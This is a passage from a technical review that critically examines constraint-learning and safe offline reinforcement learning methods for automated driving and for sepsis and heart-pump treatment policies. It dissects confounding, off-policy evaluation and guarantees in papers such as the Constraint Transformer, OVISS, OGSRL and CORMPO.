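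The training objective as Geng and colleagues write it has a further problem. The log-likelihood should include a normalising term that changes with φ, like Z(C) in Scobee and Sastry's method, but the paper treats this term as a constant. The best solution is then φ = 0 for every transition, which forbids nothing. The paper's maps show forbidden areas that line up with obstacles, so the actual training presumably avoided this outcome, but the formula doesn't show how.

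*DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns one constraint from several tasks. It evaluates its policies on the true costs, a more informative measure, and withholds those costs during training. The driving test uses a simulated junction with up to 15 surrounding vehicles and no recorded human driving. The demonstrations show left and right turns, and the car then has to reach a new destination among more aggressive drivers.

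The constraint covers speeding, following too closely, colliding and leaving the road. Yoo and Seo define these four events by hand, so DIAL only has to learn how often each may occur. This is much easier than discovering from raw trajectories that following distance matters. The true limits are 20% for speeding and for following too closely, 5% for collisions and 10% for leaving the road.

DIAL's policies earned more reward and committed fewer violations with more demonstrations. The maximum-entropy constraint method became too cautious, while a reward-learning method still violated the constraints often. A convex-hull method similar to CoCoRL did slightly better than DIAL on the new driving task with few demonstrations, but improved little as demonstrations were added.

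The clearest results come from simpler control tasks. In one, a cart must balance a pole without leaving a marked zone, with a cost limit of 5. DIAL's average cost was 3.7, compared with 86.1 for the maximum-entropy constraint method and 99.4 for reward learning, although all three earned nearly the same reward. These costs are measured against the true constraint, but they are weak evidence about motorway driving.

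### The law, common practice or the careful minority

Human driving data inevitably include people who tailgate or speed. Soft constraints like those of Gaurav and colleagues tolerate occasional violations, but a policy that satisfies them can adopt a minority's habit on every trip. Suppose one driver in ten tailgates for 50 seconds on every trip and the others never do, so the average is five seconds per trip. A policy that tailgates for five seconds on every trip has the same average, so it satisfies the constraint even though nine out of ten drivers never tailgate.

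Yoo and Seo let the user adjust for such habits with a risk setting. They recommend a cautious setting if the demonstrators operate close to the safety boundary and a bolder one if they stay well away from it. To choose, the user must already know roughly where the boundary is. For human drivers, that means first deciding what counts as acceptable driving.

The law is an obvious source of constraints. Legal limits are public, engineers can check compliance directly, and the limits do not loosen when more people speed. A manufacturer would also struggle to defend a car that breaks the law because the drivers in its training data did. But the law leaves much of driving to judgement, and some German motorways have no general speed limit. Rigid rules can also cause new dangers. For example, Liu and colleagues' agents left the road to keep a 60-metre gap.

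Common driving practice covers many situations where the law sets no specific number, such as how much room to leave a parked car on a narrow street. Following it also makes a car easier for others to anticipate, which Rezaee and Yadmellat consider a reasonable expectation of automated vehicles. However, a practice's popularity is poor evidence that it is safe, since even risky habits such as tailgating usually don't end in a crash.

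A following distance that is unsafe for human drivers could be safe for an automated car that copies it, provided the car reacts quickly enough and its brakes are as good as those of the car ahead. If two cars travel at 30 m/s and can brake equally hard, the car behind needs a gap of at least 30 metres for every second it takes to react. A driver who follows at 20 metres and reacts in one second will therefore hit the car in front if it brakes hard to a stop, but an automated car that reacts in half a second needs only 15 metres. Responsibility-sensitive safety, a rule-based approach to driving, calculates minimum gaps from reaction times and braking in a similar way.

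The third option is to learn only from careful drivers. This fits most inference methods, which assume that the demonstrators obey the constraint, and it avoids teaching the car to tailgate. However, researchers have to decide who is careful. If they keep only drivers who leave a gap of at least two seconds, the algorithm will just recover the rule they used to select the data. Careful drivers may also avoid busy roads, which would leave few examples of dense traffic.

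Recordings seem more useful for learning how a limit should vary than for setting its level. With all three of their methods, Gaurav and colleagues found that the gap should grow with speed, but their result of three to four seconds may reflect how busy the road was more than what is safe. It therefore makes sense to learn the effects of traffic, weather and road width from human drivers, and to take the minimum gap or maximum speed from the law or from braking calculations. A car designed this way would sometimes drive more slowly than the traffic around it, so its designers would also have to test how other drivers react.

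## Constraints learned from patient records

Researchers can test a doubtful driving constraint by breaking it in a simulator and seeing whether the car crashes, but they cannot give patients a suspect dose to find out whether clinicians were right to avoid it. Patient records also leave out many of the reasons for a decision. For example, the records used in *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS; Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) did not include the source of the infection or when clinicians brought it under control. Clinicians also give the strongest treatment to the sickest patients, so high doses and deaths occur together even when the doses help.

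### When a necessary dose looks harmful

This last problem is *confounding by severity*. Suppose 1,000 patients receive either a high or a low vasopressor dose, and the high dose lowers every patient's risk of death.

| Patients | Dose | Number | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe shock | High | 160 | 80 | 50% |
| Severe shock | Low | 40 | 28 | 70% |
| Milder shock | High | 40 | 2 | 5% |
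| Milder shock | Low | 760 | 76 | 10% |
| All | High | 200 | 82 | 41% |
| All | Low | 800 | 104 | 13% |

Overall, the high dose looks three times as deadly as the low one, because four-fifths of the patients who got it were in severe shock. An analyst who knows how severe each case was can compare similar patients and see that the high dose helps. If the chart doesn't record severity, a method that learns from deaths will classify the high dose as harmful.

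A method that infers constraints from what clinicians avoid makes the same mistake. Without severity, all 1,000 patients are in the same state, and clinicians chose the high dose for only 20% of them. An unconstrained learner with an assumed reward for restoring blood pressure would give the high dose to almost everyone, so inverse constraint learning infers a constraint against high doses from the clinicians' restraint. A policy that followed this constraint and gave everyone the low dose would raise deaths from 186 to 220. A softer limit that allowed the high dose for 20% of patients would still lead to about 204 deaths, because the policy had no information about which patients needed it.

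A patient's history can supply some of the missing information. If two patients have the same blood pressure, the one whose dose has been rising for hours is probably sicker than the one whose dose has been falling.

### How the Constraint Transformer works

Fang and colleagues designed the Constraint Transformer to use this history and to learn from charts without a simulator. The procedure has four steps:

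1. Train a network on the charts to predict the clinicians' next doses, the patient's next state and the next reward. The reward falls when a patient's SOFA score, a rating of organ failure from 0 to 24, is high or rising.
2. Set a target reward higher than clinicians achieved and let the network generate treatment courses of ten four-hour steps. Label these courses as violations.
3. Train a second network, the Constraint Transformer itself, to give high costs to the generated courses and low costs to the recorded ones.
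4. Train a policy to maximise reward while keeping its expected cost below a limit.

A transformer is the type of network behind today's chatbots. It processes a sequence using *attention*, which calculates how much each item should influence the result. In this case the attention is *causal*, so the cost c_t at step t depends only on the states and doses up to that step. Another attention layer then gives each step a weight w_t, and the cost of the whole course τ is

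$$C(\tau) = \sum_{t} w_t\, c_t$$

Suppose the dose is steady in one step, with a cost of 0.2, and jumps in the next, with a cost of 0.9. With equal weights the weighted average is 0.55, but if the jump gets 80% of the weight, it is 0.76. The extra layer is meant to give critical moments more weight. When Fang and colleagues removed it, the cost no longer rose with mortality.

The second step of the procedure assumes that a course of treatment with an unusually high reward must be unsafe. Counterfactual KKT uses similar reasoning, but Zhang and colleagues could check their altered robot trajectories against the true constraint. In medicine, the true constraint isn't known. Fang and colleagues found that most of the generated doses were within the normal range and only some were inappropriate for the patient's condition, so the procedure also labels a lot of ordinary treatment as a violation.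 It would also mislabel a treatment that was better than usual care.

The learned cost was higher for patients with high SOFA scores, high lactate (a sign of poor circulation) or abnormal blood pressure, and mortality rose with the cost. Fang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cost reflects the quality of treatment decisions. But sicker patients would have higher costs and die more often even if they all received the best possible care.

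### What the experiments measured

The sepsis experiment used 14,313 patients from MIMIC-III for training and 6,275 for validation, with 48 indicators at each step. To score a policy, Fang and colleagues took equal numbers of patients who survived and patients who died under their clinicians' care. They compared the policy's dose for each patient with the recorded dose and selected the half of the patients with the smallest differences. The score is the percentage of survivors in that half, so a policy whose agreement with clinicians is unrelated to survival scores 50%.

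The table shows the scores for fluids and vasopressors combined. Fang and colleagues paired four constrained learning algorithms with different constraints, including a handwritten limit on both doses and a cost function generated by the language model GPT-4.

| Algorithm | No constraint | Handwritten | GPT-4 | Constraint Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOCE | 51.00% | 49.40% | 50.70% | 56.15% |
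| COptiDICE | 51.25% | 53.90% | 54.35% | 54.60% |
| BCQ-Lagrangian | 49.35% | 53.69% | 57.88% | 54.49% |
| Constrained decision transformer | 58.90% | 57.80% | 56.35% | 60.00% |

DDPG, the unconstrained algorithm that often recommended very high doses, scored 51.15%. The paper's reported improvement of 8.85% is the percentage-point difference between this score and the 60.00% in the table. Most of the improvement came from the constrained decision transformer, a policy network that also uses the patient's history and scored 58.90% without any constraint. The learned constraint added 1.1 points, less than the standard deviation of either score. It made a larger difference, between 3 and 5 points, to the other three algorithms.

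Fang and colleagues also report that two unsafe behaviours, excessive vasopressor doses and sudden changes in dose, fell to zero. This is accurate, but the policy's highest dose for any patient was 0.11 micrograms per kilogram per minute, at the bottom of the typical range, so it could not exceed the danger threshold of 0.75 or change the dose by that much. Fang and colleagues reject the handwritten constraint as overly conservative because it practically eliminated the drug, but they consider 0.11 appropriate. Clinicians sometimes gave more than 0.75, and some of those patients may have needed it.

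The policy's maximum vasopressor dose of 0.11 is hard to reconcile with a separate comparison, in which its root-mean-square difference from the clinicians' doses was 1.13. In that comparison, a policy that gives no drug differed by 0.32, so if both tests used the same units and patients, a policy with a maximum of 0.11 could differ by at most 0.43.

In the ventilation experiment, the policy chose a ventilator's pressure and oxygen settings, each from seven levels. Mortality was higher when the recorded settings were further from the policy's, which Fang and colleagues treat as evidence for the policy. On one estimate of total reward, the policy scored 0.86, higher than other learned policies but lower than the 1.01 scored by a crude rule that always chose the maximum settings.

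### Why agreement on survivors is weak evidence

The measure of agreement can rank policies in the wrong order. In a sample of 100 survivors and 100 patients who died, drawn from the invented example, about 86 of the survivors and 56 of the others received the low dose. A policy that always recommends the low dose exactly matches the records of the patients who received it. About 60% of those patients survived, so the policy scores 60%. A policy that always recommends the high dose scores about 40%, if we break ties at random. Yet always giving the low dose would lead to 220 deaths per 1,000 patients, compared with 140 for the high dose.

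The low-dose policy scores well because it matches clinicians' doses mainly for patients in milder shock, who usually survive on either dose. The Constraint Transformer's policy also gives low doses to everyone, so its score of 60% could have the same explanation.

Komorowski and colleagues published the best-known model for sepsis treatment, the AI Clinician, in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. They reported that mortality was lowest among patients whose recorded doses matched the model's recommendations. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the model had learned optimal treatment. They noted, and Fang and colleagues repeat, that clinicians typically set a target for mean arterial pressure, such as 65 mmHg, and give vasopressors until the patient reaches it. The recorded dose therefore partly measures how hard it was to restore the patient's blood pressure. A patient who received much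 more than the model recommended may have died because the shock resisted treatment, not because the dose was too high.

### Estimating results from other people's decisions

*Off-policy evaluation* uses data collected under one policy to estimate how another would perform. One common method, *importance sampling*, gives more weight to patients whose recorded treatment is likely under the new policy. The weight of patient i is

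$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t|s_t)}$$

Here π is the new policy and π_b is the clinicians' policy, which researchers have to estimate from the charts. The weighted version of the method averages the patients' total rewards G_i:

$$\hat{V} = \frac{\sum_i w_i G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose clinicians choose between two doses with equal probability, while the new policy always gives the higher one. A patient's weight doubles with each matching decision and drops to zero at the first mismatch. After ten decisions, about one patient in 1,024 still has a nonzero weight, and that weight is 1,024. In a study of 10,000 patients, about ten would determine the result.

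Even if clinicians choose the new policy's action 90% of the time, a patient whose treatment matches the policy for 120 hourly decisions has a weight of about 310,000. A study of 10,000 patients would probably include no such patient.

Dividing by the total weight keeps the estimate within the range of observed rewards, but a single patient can still dominate it. If three patients have weights of 1,000, 10 and 10, and only the first died, the estimated survival rate is 2%. If the first had lived, the estimate would be 100%. The method also assumes that the charts include everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome, so it does not correct for unrecorded severity.

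*Doubly robust* estimators combine these weights with a learned model of each action's value, and are meant to be accurate if either the weights or the model is right. Among the ten policies that Fang and colleagues compared, the Constraint Transformer's sepsis policy ranked first by weighted importance sampling (−3.51) but last by the doubly robust estimate (−3.08), behind giving no drugs (−1.55) and choosing doses at random (−0.35).

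*Model-based evaluation* instead builds a simulated patient from the records and lets the policy treat it. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for sepsis with MIMIC-III data, using variables that change over time, such as oxygen levels, lactate and urine output. The simulation avoids exploding weights and can test any dose. However, it must extrapolate for doses clinicians rarely gave, and if its builders do not account for how sick patients were, the simulated patients may get worse on treatments that help real ones.

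In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) warn that earlier studies often used strategies that can lead to overfitted policies and inaccurate evaluations. They attribute this to the lack of a standard procedure and propose one.

### What OVISS adds

OVISS is a much larger test, and it adjusts for recorded differences between patients. Its learned rule determines every hour whether to start vasopressin in a patient with septic shock who is already receiving norepinephrine. Kalimouttou and colleagues trained the rule on 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. They tested it in a small internal check and on 10,217 patients from 227 other US hospitals.

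The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, while clinicians started it in 31%. It would also have started it at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute instead of 0.37. An inverse constraint method might infer a limit from the clinicians' restraint, which OVISS treats as a missed opportunity for treatment.

When clinicians acted as the rule recommended, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). Weighted importance sampling also favoured the rule. Kalimouttou and colleagues ran two tests in which a real effect of the rule should not appear. In one, they checked whether the rule predicted deaths in odd- rather than even-numbered time blocks. Neither test showed a significant association.

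In other checks, the association with mortality was no longer significant when the discount factor was lowered from 0.99 to 0.95, when the steps were two hours long, or when each part of the reward had equal weight. The *E-value* was 1.46, which means that an unmeasured factor could explain the whole result if it were associated with both following the rule and survival by a ratio of about 1.46 each. Prompt antibiotics are a plausible candidate, because the records did not include them and a team that gives antibiotics quickly may also start vasopressin early.

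Murray and colleagues add that the estimated benefit is larger than expected from earlier trials. A meta-analysis of randomised trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). They also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison, one of which started vasopressin only once norepinephrine exceeded 0.7. A threshold of 0.25 would be closer to current guidelines, and OVISS does not show whether its model would do better than a rule using that threshold.

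In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, critical-care physician Natalie Achamallah cautions that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do. Kalimouttou and colleagues call for randomised trials before anyone uses the rule at the bedside.

The VASSPR trial can show whether starting vasopressin earlier helps, though it does not test the OVISS rule itself. According to *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial*, hospitals switch, in a randomised order, between starting vasopressin when the patient's other vasopressors reach the equivalent of 0.1 micrograms of norepinephrine per kilogram per minute and waiting until they reach 0.4. Random assignment means sicker patients should not systematically end up in one group.

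### Clinicians and patients with different goals

A method that assumes every patient has the same goal could learn the wrong constraints even from complete charts. One cancer patient may accept severe side effects to live longer, while another prefers a gentler treatment. If the method assumes that both want only to survive, it may treat the second patient's preference as a medical constraint.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to separate preferences from constraints. Their method, MOCI, sorts demonstrations into groups, learns a different reward for each group and looks for constraints that all the groups obey. It repeats three steps:

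1. Estimate how likely each trajectory is to belong to each group.
2. Adjust each group's reward to match its trajectories.
3. Add forbidden states one at a time, much as Scobee and Sastry's algorithm does, but judge each by the demonstrations of all the groups together.

Shah and colleagues propose cancer treatment as a future application, but their experiments used only small grids. In the main experiment, ten demonstrations came from a simulated traveller who preferred grass and ten from one who preferred rocks, and neither could cross water. MOCI identified the water as forbidden and learned both preferences. It also marked as forbidden several harmless squares that neither traveller had visited.

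The mean squared error of MOCI's constraints was 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a maximum-likelihood method and 0.36 for Anwar and colleagues' method. In 50 further runs, MOCI's average error was 0.023 with two groups and 0.027 with only one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Its advantage over the older methods must therefore come mostly from parts of the procedure other than separating the two groups. MOCI requires the user to know the number of groups in advance, and it cannot learn limits that experts occasionally exceed.

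### Learning from deaths instead of avoidance

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, use patient outcomes to look for dangerous treatments. They define a *dead-end*, the medical counterpart of the backward reachable tube, as a state from which the patient will die whatever treatment follows. The aim is to avoid treatments that lead to dead-ends. They argue that identifying these treatments takes less data than finding the best one, because a treatment can be clearly bad even if the best alternative is unknown.

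Their method trains two networks. The first receives a reward of −1 when a patient dies and 0 otherwise, without discounting. If its value estimate Q_D(s,a) is exact, −Q_D is the lowest achievable probability of death after treatment a, assuming the best possible care from then on. The second network receives +1 for recovery and estimates the chance of reaching it. A policy is *secure* if it satisfies

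$$\pi(a|s) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

If a treatment leads to death at least 80% of the time even with the best later care, the policy may choose it at most 20% of the time. In a dead-end, where every treatment leads to death, the limit is zero for all of them, so the rule is useful only before the patient reaches that state.

Fatemi and colleagues trained the networks on MIMIC-III records of sepsis patients. The full dataset covered 19,611 patients, of whom 1,881 died. In the test data, the method flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false-positive rate of 0.6%. If these rates applied to all 282 non-survivors and 2,660 survivors in the test data, the method would raise about 34 flags for patients who died and 16 for patients who lived. A survivor cannot have been in a dead-end, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. The share is this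 high because far more patients survived than died.

The flags for patients who died may also be wrong. Some of the deaths in the records came after clinicians withdrew life support or the patient asked to stop treatment. Fatemi and colleagues cite notes about a move to "comfort measures only" as confirmation that dead-ends exist, but death after treatment stops does not prove that more treatment would have failed.

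Fatemi and colleagues also examined 77 survivors and 74 non-survivors around the time of their first flag. The two groups had similar SOFA scores and value estimates beforehand, and doses of fluids and vasopressors rose sharply four to eight hours before the flag. They suggest that treatment may have contributed to the decline. Alternatively, clinicians may have raised the doses because they noticed a deterioration that the records did not capture. Fatemi and colleagues leave separating these causes to future work, and warn against using the flags to deny anyone treatment.

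*Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) extends the approach to risk-sensitive learning, which gives bad outcomes more weight than an ordinary average does. This can make warnings more cautious, but it does not remove the confounding.

Learning from deaths and learning from avoidance can each reveal dangers that the other misses. Deaths might reveal that clinicians routinely give too much fluid, which their behaviour alone would not show. When clinicians never give a certain dose, there are no deaths to learn from, but their avoidance may be informative. A constraint that both approaches support can still be wrong. In the invented example, clinicians rarely give the high dose and many of the patients who receive it die, so both approaches would rule it out even though it saves lives.

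## Guardian models that restrict a treatment policy during training

Patient records show which treatments clinicians gave to which patients, though they are often not enough to determine whether a treatment is harmful. A *guardian* is a model of the data support, meaning the patient states and treatments that the records cover. While a policy trains, the guardian penalises or excludes states and treatments outside that support, so that training does not favour a treatment whose high estimated value is not based on data.

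A guardian measures familiarity, not harm, so designers have to add known medical limits separately.

### Familiar treatments can lead to unfamiliar patients

Researchers usually compare guardians with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which lowers the inflated values of untried actions. For each recorded state s and recorded action a_D, CQL adds this term to the training loss:

$$\alpha\left[\log\sum_{a} e^{Q(s,a)} - Q(s,a_D)\right]$$

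α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose there are two doses, and the network values the recorded one at 2 and the untried one at 5. The expression in brackets then equals 3.05. If training lowers the value of the untried dose to 1, the expression falls to 0.31. *Deep offline reinforcement learning for real-world treatment optimization applications* (2023) recommends CQL for medical records because most treatment studies use algorithms that perform poorly when they cannot try out actions.

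CQL makes this correction only in recorded states. Suppose clinicians often give sepsis patients half a litre of fluid in a four-hour window, but usually stop after the first day. A policy that repeats this ordinary dose for 72 hours gives nine litres, which may put the patient in a condition the records do not cover.

Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies*, designed a guardian that covers states as well as actions. They developed their method, OGSRL, because even familiar actions often lead to unfamiliar states, as they explain in their conference slides.

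### How OGSRL trains a policy

The method has four steps:

1. Treat each recorded state and treatment as a point x, and find the smallest region that leaves out no more than a chosen share of the points. The region consists of all x for which q(x) ≤ 1, where q is a polynomial that is never negative.
2. Build a patient model from the records to predict the next state after each treatment.
3. Define an out-of-distribution cost ĝ, which is 1 if a state and treatment fall outside the region and 0 otherwise. Define separate costs for oxygen saturation below 92% and urine output below 0.5 millilitres per kilogram per hour.
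4. Let a policy treat simulated patients, and train it to maximise reward while keeping each expected total cost within its limit.

The last step is a constrained Markov decision process with staying within the data support as an added constraint. If the out-of-distribution limit is 0.05 and the discount factor is 0.99, at most about 6% of simulated patients can leave that support within 20 steps. The figure is slightly above 5% because later departures are discounted more.

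The medical limits are averages too, so some patients' oxygen saturation can still fall below 92%.

### What the guarantee assumes

Yan and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the out-of-distribution limit stays within the true data support for a set number of steps, with probability at least 1 − δ − β. Here β is the risk that the policy leaves the learned region, and δ is the risk that the learned region extends beyond the true support. They then prove that the policy also meets the medical limits and earns close to the best achievable reward, with probability at least 1 − 2β − 4δ, provided that training uses limits strict enough to allow for errors in the patient model.

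The proofs assume that the density of the data varies smoothly and never falls below some minimum inside the support. Yan and colleagues admit that this minimum is a strong assumption in general. They defend it by arguing that offline learning should not consider very improbable situations, but in a hospital those include patients with rare conditions.

The formula for δ in the May 2025 preprint also has a problem. With N data points, the theorem gives

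$$\delta \le e^{-2N^2(\alpha_c-\alpha)}, \qquad\text{but the proof arrives at}\qquad \delta \le e^{-2N(\alpha_c-\alpha)^2}$$

Here α_c is the share of recorded points that the learned region may leave out, and α is the corresponding share for an ideal region. If the two differ by 0.01, the theorem requires 13 data points to bring δ down to 5%, while the proof requires about 15,000. These points should also be independent, but successive readings from one patient are not. The proof then assumes that the learned region lies inside the ideal one because its volume is smaller, but a smaller region can lie outside a larger one.

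The second result also needs an accurate patient model, and its error bound shrinks very slowly when there are many variables. The sepsis experiment used 13 state features and two treatments, so the model has to estimate a density in 28 dimensions: the current state, the treatment and the next state. The bound contains the term

$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{N h^{28}}}$$

where h is the width over which the density estimate smooths the data. With h at 0.5 and δ at 5%, it would take about 80 billion recorded steps to bring this term down to 0.1. The sepsis dataset has fewer than 400,000.

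The experiments also use a different guardian from the one in the proofs. Fitting the polynomial becomes too slow for large datasets, so Yan and colleagues replaced it with a kernel density estimate, which scores a point by how many recorded points lie nearby. They set the threshold so that a chosen share of the recorded points falls outside the permitted region. The replacement is sensible, but the theorem about the polynomial region does not cover it.

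### The sepsis experiment

Yan and colleagues used 18,923 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III, divided into four-hour steps. The policy chose a volume of intravenous fluid and a maximum vasopressor dose at each step. The reward was 1 divided by the SOFA score, so it rose as organ failure decreased.

The guardian was added to four algorithms. Two were CQL and a variant of it from the 2023 treatment study. The other two, trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and constrained policy optimisation (CPO), learned by treating simulated patients, and only CPO had the medical limits. CPO with the guardian is the full OGSRL method. In the table, agreement is the share of steps at which the policy's treatment was close to the clinicians'.

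| Policy | Agreement with clinicians | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|---|
| CQL | 78.9% | 4.86% |
| CQL with guardian | 90.9% | 5.53% |
| CQL variant | 82.7% | 4.81% |
| CQL variant with guardian | 82.7% | 5.17% |
| TRPO | 0.004% | Not available |
| TRPO with guardian | 57.1% | 2.32% |
| CPO | 0.004% | Not available |
| CPO with guardian | 54.9% | 1.38% |
| Standard care | – | 6.32% |

The full method's estimated mortality is 78% below that for standard care, and its reward was 51% higher. The guardian clearly mattered for the two algorithms that learned from simulated patients. Without it, they changed doses wildly, produced simulations too unstable for a mortality estimate, and almost never agreed with clinicians. Yan and colleagues used a nearest-neighbour patient model, which helps to explain this. If a policy gives ten times the highest recorded dose, the model can only predict the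 result from patients who received far less, so an absurd treatment can look harmless.

For CQL, the guardian raised agreement by 12 percentage points but also raised estimated mortality from 4.86% to 5.53%. Estimated mortality also rose for the CQL variant. These are the only two comparisons the table allows, and they contradict the statement in the paper's discussion that guardians further reduced mortality estimates. The rise for CQL is only slightly larger than the standard deviation across its five training runs, so it may be partly chance. A rise would also be expected if the guardian moved the policy towards standard care, which had a higher estimated mortality than CQL.

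In the CQL version, the guardian assigns a large negative value to the next state and action if they fall outside the region. That next state comes from the records, so this version does not directly check where a policy's own treatments would take a patient over several days.

The simulations also give some evidence about the separate effects of the guardian and the medical limits. Compared with standard care, the full method reduced unsafe oxygen readings by 49.8% and unsafe urine output by 19.6%. TRPO with the guardian but no medical limits reduced unsafe urine output by 19.0%, so the explicit urine limit seems to have added little. The limits did help when there was no guardian. TRPO alone increased unsafe oxygen readings by 90.7%, while CPO alone reduced unsafe readings.

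### Why a 78% reduction is not a clinical result

No patient received OGSRL's treatments. The mortality estimate is the share of simulated patients who entered a "dead" state before the simulation ended. Each simulation covered about three days, so later deaths did not count.

The nearest-neighbour patient model was used both to train the policy and to test it. If the model makes a treatment look better than it is, training steers the policy towards that treatment, and the test then counts the error as a success. A guardian reduces this risk in regions with little data, but the patient model can also be wrong about common treatments.

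Confounding by severity is a likely source of such errors, because the 13 features include neither blood pressure nor lactate. Yan and colleagues chose the time-varying features by their correlation with the SOFA score.

The choice of test also matters. *Reinforcement Learning In Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reexamination* describes more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset, in which the performance of algorithms varied significantly with the evaluation metric and with how researchers defined states, actions and rewards. The abstract of the conference version of the OGSRL paper by Yan and colleagues repeats the 78% figure and correctly calls it a reduction in mortality *estimates*. The figure is a reason to test the method further, but it is weak evidence of how many lives the policy would save.

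### CORMPO and heart pumps

In *Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices*, Tumay, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied a guardian to a different decision, how to wean patients off a heart pump. Their patients had cardiogenic shock, in which the heart is too weak to supply the organs with blood. The pump sits inside the heart and pushes blood from the left ventricle into the aorta. In *weaning*, clinicians lower the pump's support level in steps as the patient recovers. There are eight levels, from P9 down to P2, and care teams differ widely in how they wean patients.

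The method, CORMPO, turns the guardian into an adjustment to the reward instead of a separate constraint. If p(s,a) is the estimated density of the data around a state and action, and τ is a threshold, then

$$u(s,a) = \tau - \log p(s,a), \qquad \tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Actions below the density threshold have a positive u and lose reward, while those above it have a negative u and earn a bonus. Suppose P6 and P4 are both well covered for a type of patient, but P6 is ten times as common. CORMPO then gives P6 an advantage of 2.3λ at every step, even if the data are good enough to evaluate both. This advantage is only about 0.01 with the λ of 0.005 that Tumay and colleagues used on patient data, but 0.18 with the λ of 0.08 they used on noisy synthetic data.

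Restricting a policy by data density has an advantage over the more common practice of penalising actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. Outcomes can be hard to predict because the data contain few examples or because patients naturally vary, so penalising unpredictability also discourages familiar treatments with variable results.

Tumay and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with added noise. CORMPO's reward was 0.08% lower than when it was trained on clean data, while the reward of MOPO, which penalises uncertain predictions, was 10.6% lower. However, they also changed CORMPO's settings for the noisy data and made the density adjustment 16 times as strong, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of noise.

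### The digital twin and the bounds

To simulate patients, Tumay and colleagues trained a *digital twin*, a transformer that takes an hour of readings and a pump level and predicts the next hour. The training data came from the same group of 379 patients, whose records averaged 65.5 hours. The twin's average error was 4.90 when the pump level stayed the same and 7.47 when it changed, so it is less accurate during weaning, which it is meant to simulate.

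CORMPO's first theorem limits how far the policy's real performance can fall below its simulated performance:

$$\eta(\pi) \ge \tilde\eta(\pi) - \frac{\gamma c\,\varepsilon + \beta}{1-\gamma}$$

Here η is the expected total reward for real patients, and η̃ is the total in the twin after the density adjustment. The twin's error on well-covered data is ε, the largest possible total reward is c, and β is λ times the average size of the familiarity bonus. A larger bonus weakens the guarantee because it raises the simulated score without helping the patient.

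The experiments used a discount factor of 0.99 and kept physiological rewards between −2 and 2, which makes c equal to 200 and the term subtracted in the theorem 19,800ε. The best and worst possible total discounted rewards differ by 400, so the bound is useful only if ε is below about 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 2. A second theorem, which compares CORMPO's policy with the best policy that stays in well-covered regions, contains the same error term.

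The theory also requires λ to equal γcC, where C describes how quickly the twin's errors grow as the data become sparse. A λ of 0.005 meets this requirement only if C is about 0.000025. Tumay and colleagues picked the settings that scored best in the twin rather than deriving λ from this formula. The theorems explain why penalising sparse data can help, but they do not certify the policy tested in the experiments.

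### Six simulated hours

The main test on patient data used 1,000 simulated six-hour episodes, repeated for five training runs. The reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility (how much blood pressure rises and falls with each heartbeat). The penalty for sudden changes counts only jumps of more than two pump levels. A higher weaning score is better.

| Policy | Physiological reward | Sudden changes | Weaning score |
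|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 0.557 | 1.79 | 0.053 |
| Behaviour cloning | 0.175 | 0.068 | 0.345 |
| MBPO (no guardian) | 0.420 | 0.459 | 0.147 |
| MOPO (penalty for uncertainty) | 0.373 | 0.984 | 0.042 |
| SVR (lower values for unsupported actions) | 0.530 | 0.599 | 0.166 |
| CORMPO | 0.687 | 0.018 | 0.173 |

CORMPO earned 23% more reward than the clinicians' recorded decisions did in the same twin, and made far fewer sudden changes. Behaviour cloning had twice CORMPO's weaning score (0.345 against 0.173) but the lowest reward, perhaps because it lowered support before patients were ready. CORMPO's score is equivalent to lowering the pump by about one level over six stable hours, and behaviour cloning's to lowering it by about two. Six hours is too short to show whether patients eventually managed without the pump.

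As with OGSRL, the researchers tested the policy in the model they had used to develop it. They chose its settings by their scores in the twin, which favors settings that score well because of the twin's errors. When they replayed the clinicians' decisions in the twin, the rewards were mostly higher than those from the patients' actual readings, by as much as 60%. CORMPO's reward also depended on the density estimate, and fell to 0.516, slightly below SVR's, when a neural density model called RealNVP replaced the kernel estimate.

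The researchers also designed the metrics themselves. They call the definitions "author-designed proxies" based on device guidance, and plan to have intensive-care doctors review them. Under one definition, patients are stable if their blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility are above certain minimums, but there is no maximum heart rate, so a patient with a heart rate of 180 beats per minute can qualify. The definition in the final test depends only on how quickly the readings change, so a patient whose blood pressure is steady but dangerously low can count as ready for weaning.

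The printed formula for the weaning score also never gives points for lowering the pump level, apparently because of a sign error. When training on patient data, Tumay and colleagues set the weight of the weaning score to zero, so the policy received no direct reward for weaning. Abiomed, which makes such pumps, partly funded the work and employs one of its authors. Doctors with no stake in the device would be the best judges of the metrics.

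### When common practice is harmful

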